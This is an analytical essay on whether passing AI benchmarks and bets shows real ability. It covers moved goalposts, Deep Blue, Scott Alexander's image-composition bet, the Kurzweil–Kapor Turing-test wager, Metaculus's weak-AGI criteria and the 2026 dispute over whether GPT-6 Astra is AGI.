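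Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific tasks in a specific setting. For broader questions, they prefer methods such as analysing a system's errors or building sets of items that each probe one skill. Koyejo replies that critics like them attack the use of a benchmark as a certificate and then conclude that benchmarks in general are broken, when researchers mostly defend using a benchmark as a compass. This is a little unfair to Raji and colleagues, since they explicitly accept that benchmarks are useful. It also doesn't answer their complaint about arbitrary tasks, because a benchmark built from such tasks can lead a whole field in an arbitrary direction even when it is used only as a compass.

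A benchmark's finite size isn't a decisive fault either, since an opinion poll can estimate the views of millions by questioning a thousand people. But a pollster can draw at random from a list of the population, and nobody has a list of everything that language understanding includes. The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns how designers choose the items. Freiesleben's network partly answers it, because designers could use a theory to decide which tasks belong to an ability and how much each should count. Raji and colleagues themselves complain that designers don't choose tasks with reference to theories of cognitive abilities.

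*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes another approach, estimating abilities in a way that doesn't depend on the mix of items. Similarly, in high jumping, the share of jumps an athlete clears depends on where the officials set the bar, but the height at which the athlete starts to fail does not. Such an estimate wouldn't change with the choice of pictures, as the retest's score does. But it can't cover abilities for which the test has no items, and the paper acknowledges that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people use a language model for.

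Tests of people are finite too. A driving examiner watches someone for less than an hour and then trusts them on roads that weren't on the route. This works reasonably well because people who can handle one junction and one roundabout can usually handle others, as long experience has shown. Researchers have to establish separately whether skills go together in the same way in a language model, and so far the evidence comes mostly from comparing one short test with another.

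## Arguments over whether a passed test counts

Checking a score against other tests or real work can take months, but people start arguing about a pass on the day it happens. Many of these arguments are about what the test was supposed to show.

### Three positions

Defenders of a pass usually argue that the designers published the conditions, a system met them, and only then did critics say the test had never measured the ability. Adding requirements after the fact is known as moving the goalposts. If critics can discount every test once a machine has passed it, no result can count against them. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) recorded an early version of this complaint, the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. This is now known as the AI effect.

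The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that every time people have said a task needs "real understanding", a system has later done it with better pattern-matching. He thinks understanding is just what we call sufficiently deep pattern-matching. One such surprise may have a special explanation, but after several, the critics' theory about which tasks need understanding has a bad record, even if each excuse sounded reasonable.

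Other people regard passing a test as only a sign of the ability. Someone proposes a test because they expect that only a capable system could pass it. If that expectation is wrong, keeping to the original standard means crediting a system with an ability it may lack. The designers of the Winograd schemas came to this view of their own test after systems had passed it, which leaves them open to the charge of moving the goalposts. Some designers avoid this charge by saying beforehand that a pass won't be proof.

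A third view is that performance is what matters, however a system achieves it. People judge one another this way, without examining each other's brains. Andy Matuschak, who researches software for learning, calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the breadth of human ability). His reason is that GPT-4 almost always did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks.

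A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether it matters how systems reason if they eventually seem to be reasoning "in every case". A benchmark covers only a few cases, so someone who cares only about performance can still reject a pass if the system does badly on the next hundred tasks. This view rules out only objections to inner workings that don't affect what a system does, such as Block's objection to a machine that looks up its replies.

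### What chess was supposed to need

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess while being able to do nothing else. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

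IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. To choose a move, it searched through its own options and Kasparov's possible replies several moves ahead. It scored each resulting position on factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the king, then picked the move that would leave it best off if Kasparov replied as well as possible. Special chips let it examine up to 200 million positions a second, and grandmasters had helped to prepare its openings.

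Hofstadter had already changed his mind by then. In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, and Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

Hofstadter's response was in a sense an example of the AI effect, since he downgraded chess as soon as a machine played it well. But he also gave up his theory of what champion chess requires. The alternative was to conclude that Deep Blue had the general intelligence he had predicted, which it clearly did not. He later updated in the other direction, saying in a 2023 interview that language models had shaken some of his core beliefs about the mind.

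The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison after the 1997 match to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had compared thinking to the flapping, whereas McDermott compared it to the flying. They agreed on how the machine worked and how well it played but disagreed about what counts as "thinking", so another match would not have settled the dispute.

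John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a different complaint. Researchers often called chess the fruit fly of AI because it was a convenient subject for studying something larger. In 1997 McCarthy wrote that the field had behaved like geneticists who put their effort into breeding fruit flies for racing. He thought chess was useful for what researchers could learn from it about intelligence, and that they had learned less from a win achieved through huge searches than he had hoped.

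Some people made the opposite mistake. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), 吴 (2026) recalls that after Deep Blue, Watson and the Go program AlphaGo, people briefly thought general intelligence must be close. They too treated one hard game as a test of general intelligence.

### A bet about five pictures

Hofstadter and his readers had never agreed on what would follow if he was wrong. People who put a bet in writing have to settle that in advance.

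In June 2022 the best image generators had trouble with compositionality, or combining parts as a description specifies. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve the problem. A reader called Vitor thought solving it would take a real internal model of the world, and they bet $100.

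They agreed on five prompts:

- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, where the raven on her shoulder holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

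On June 1, 2025, the best available model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

Ten tries is generous. If a model gets any one image right with probability p, its chance of at least one success in ten is

P(prompt passed) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

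If its tries are independent and the prompts are equally hard, a model that is right one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing a given prompt and about a 77% chance of winning the bet.

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory because, by his count, Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Imagen would not produce pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He counted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because he felt that the change had made the prompt harder. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat, objecting that the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and that the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

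| Date | Image generator | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Even with terms this concrete, the verdict depended on the judge. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post by another reader, gave Imagen 3 four out of five. Forecasters also misjudged how strict the marking would be. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, shows a community estimate of 90% that Chen would declare the bet won in 2023, but he didn't. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's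 Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected a win by 2025 but wondered how well the bet measured image understanding.

By June 2025 there was little left to dispute, because ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red, given the picture's yellow tint. Without that scene, Alexander would still have had four, and he needed only three.

A day after Alexander's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but denied that this showed AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures like them. Marcus tried a new prompt describing five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The same model failed four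 times in a row. It did succeed on another new prompt, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so its success wasn't limited to the five published prompts.

The bet's written terms contain nothing about mastery. In 2022 Alexander explicitly declined to claim that Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality", but he opened his 2025 post by describing the bet as one that AI would master it. That description made the bet broader than it had been, so in this case the winner shifted the target. To his credit, he also published a harder prompt that the model still got wrong. He suggested that the model was like a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, though he admitted that it had access to the prompt the whole time.

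### Kurzweil and Kapor's rules

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor thought that human conversation draws on having a body and emotions, which a machine would lack.

Kurzweil and Kapor saw that "the Turing test" was too vague to bet on, and Kurzweil (2002) published the detailed rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*. Three judges each hold two-hour typed interviews with the computer and three people. They vote on whether each of the four is human, then rank the four by how human they seemed. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges. Its median rank must also be at least as good as that of two of the three people, so it can't pass merely because the judges are inclined to call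 everyone human. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* also quotes a rule that a session must include at least three such trials.

These rules avoid several weaknesses of earlier contests. Two hours is eight times as long as the longest games in Jones and Bergen's experiments, and the computer is compared with actual people instead of a fixed percentage. Three judges is still a small panel. If each had a 30% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the computer would win the vote in about 22% of trials, though the ranking would make a lucky pass rarer.

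The rules have already been useful in one dispute. When Eugene Goostman's promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil, who stood to win money from a pass, didn't claim it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. He could say so without changing his standard after the fact because he had published a stricter test twelve years earlier.

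People can settle this bet without agreeing about machine intelligence. If a computer passes in 2028, Kapor's side loses, but he could still be right that people draw on bodily experience to converse. The pass would show only that a machine can converse without such experience.

### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus has a newer and more ambitious attempt at putting a broad idea into writing. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date on which someone announces a single system that can do four things:

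1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schema challenge, such as WinoGrande.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
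4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, a requirement meant to exclude four specialised programs in one package. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a post by Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, listing three of the four conditions as reportedly met. According to the post, GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to meet all four conditions. The Winograd claim is also doubtful, because the condition requires a robust version of the challenge, and even the later GPT-4 scored only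 87.5% on WinoGrande. Few people would doubt that newer models can do school mathematics, but outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in their training data.

The Turing condition refers to a medal that nobody can now win. In March 2025, Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this condition was the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which someone tries to make the system fail. The administrators of the four-condition question have to decide whether the five-minute games that GPT-4.5 won are of the right "type".

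*Montezuma's Revenge* is an awkward condition for another reason. Specialised programs mastered the game years ago, but they needed billions of frames of practice, and the 100 hours allowed amount to only about 22 million at 60 frames a second. A current language model might need far less practice because it has probably read guides to the game, but it is unclear whether using that knowledge would count as learning from the screen. It is also unclear whether the game may pause while the model thinks. Finally, somebody has to run the test and announce the result, and a company has little reason to do so except to settle the question.

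Some critics say the conditions are too easy to meet, and others say they are too hard. The forum comment *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* argues that a system could meet them without being dangerous. It points out that a developer could train an existing model further on SAT problems, WinoGrande items and the required Atari game. The result would count as unified because the same network would handle everything, but it might be worse than before at unrelated tasks. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and argues that the Atari game has kept it open.

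Leaving the decision to experts would avoid these technicalities, but industry experts may be biased. One trader gave that reason for refusing to bet on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which required experts to agree that the milestone had been reached.

In a December 2024 copy of the question, forecasters' median date was October 14, 2026. Metaculus showed May 2, 2027 by July 2025, and its list of AGI questions showed August 23, 2028 a year later. The date has stayed about two years away even though models improved a great deal. These can both be true, because the forecasters are predicting when somebody will meet four particular conditions and say so publicly. People who quote the date as a forecast of general AI are reading more into it than the rules contain.

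### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 began an argument over whether AGI had arrived, with no written terms for settling it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him making a firmer claim ("I think we're there"), though he leaves readers to decide for themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not formally claim AGI.

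Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced three days later that AGI had arrived. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Brockman's reply that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

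That reply makes the claim very hard to test. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If that model might already have been AGI, Astra's far higher score, with either harness, can't settle the question.

ARC Prize noted that it had said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It called Astra meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, had praised Astra as the best model the foundation had ever tested. Live Science, writing after OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, still reported that ARC Prize refused to claim AGI.

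The two sides also defined AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is much looser. ARC Prize means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. 吴 adds that Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, by how well and how broadly they perform. 吴 also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the launch.

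Under the Charter's definition, ARC-AGI-3 is only indirect evidence because its games aren't paid work. Astra's results on two work benchmarks are more relevant. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole business workflows. Neither figure shows how people would score on the same tasks. Live Science reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked below its predecessor on another test, which covers work from 44 occupations. This evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

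ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on ARC Prize's definition because it compares how efficiently people and models learn. Using its own memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly all levels. But the definition's phrase "any skill a human can" covers far more than the benchmark's 55 small games.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". As a further test he proposed ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra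 de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that by September 6 Marcus thought Astra might be able to do one or two of the ten. He also complained that Huang had declared victory without giving a definition.

### Telling a fair objection from a moved goalpost

An objection to a pass may be a discovery about the test or an excuse. Four questions help to tell which.

It matters whether an objection was raised before a system passed the test. Once people know which system has passed, they can always find some way in which it differs from a person, but an objection published earlier can't have been made to fit the result. Hofstadter's 1996 view of chess doesn't meet this standard, because he had previously published the opposite. He was still correct that Deep Blue wasn't generally intelligent, so a late objection can be right. But objecting late damages the objector's record, which gives their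 next prediction about what a machine will need less weight.

One way to check an objection to a passed test is to ask whether it applies equally to people. If relying on memorised openings meant that Deep Blue wasn't really playing chess, the same would be true of Kasparov, who also memorised openings. The same standard can still require different evidence for a model, because a model may have practised far more than any person.

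One way to judge an objection to a passed test is to ask whether it predicts a failure that someone can look for. Critics who thought that language models solved Winograd schemas by surface clues could swap the names and see the scores fall. An objection that predicts no failure may still be philosophically interesting, but it gives a user no reason to expect trouble.

If someone argues that a passed test doesn't count but doesn't name a test that would satisfy them, their demands can grow indefinitely. Marcus reasonably replies that no single test can establish a broad ability, but someone who takes this view can still describe a body of evidence that would be enough.

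Marcus's objection to the image bet does well by most of these criteria. In June 2022, the month of the bet, he told Alexander that the real issue was the general problem, not particular prompts. He holds the model to a standard ordinary people can meet, since even someone who draws badly can give a bear three heads. He also looked for the failure he predicted and found it.

He is vaguer about what would satisfy him. He expects that people will still easily find failures of this kind at the end of 2027, but he doesn't define "easily". He found half a dozen in under an hour but doesn't report how many prompts he tried. If a model drew 95% of new scenes correctly, someone who tried 20 of them would have a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. A fairer test would use a set of new prompts, written by someone else and chosen beforehand, and give them to people as well as to the model.

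ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with what it had said at launch, so it did not move the goalposts. Its position also implies that Astra should struggle with open-ended work, and Astra's middling results on office tasks loosely fit that prediction. François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. New versions of ARC-AGI are therefore part of an announced plan, which ends when no such tasks can be created.

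ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. If most people do badly on such a test, a model's failure would no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary human ability, and Chollet's rule would not apply. Marcus's list already has this problem, though it is a good basis for a bet. Almost nobody has written a Pulitzer-worthy book, so a system could complete far fewer than eight of the tasks and still match most people.

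The same questions apply to claims of success. Brockman didn't tie his claim to a definition, a particular model or any result that would disprove it. OpenAI does have a definition, which it published eight years before the launch. Testing Astra against it would mean comparing the model's unsupervised work with people's work across a broad sample of paid jobs.
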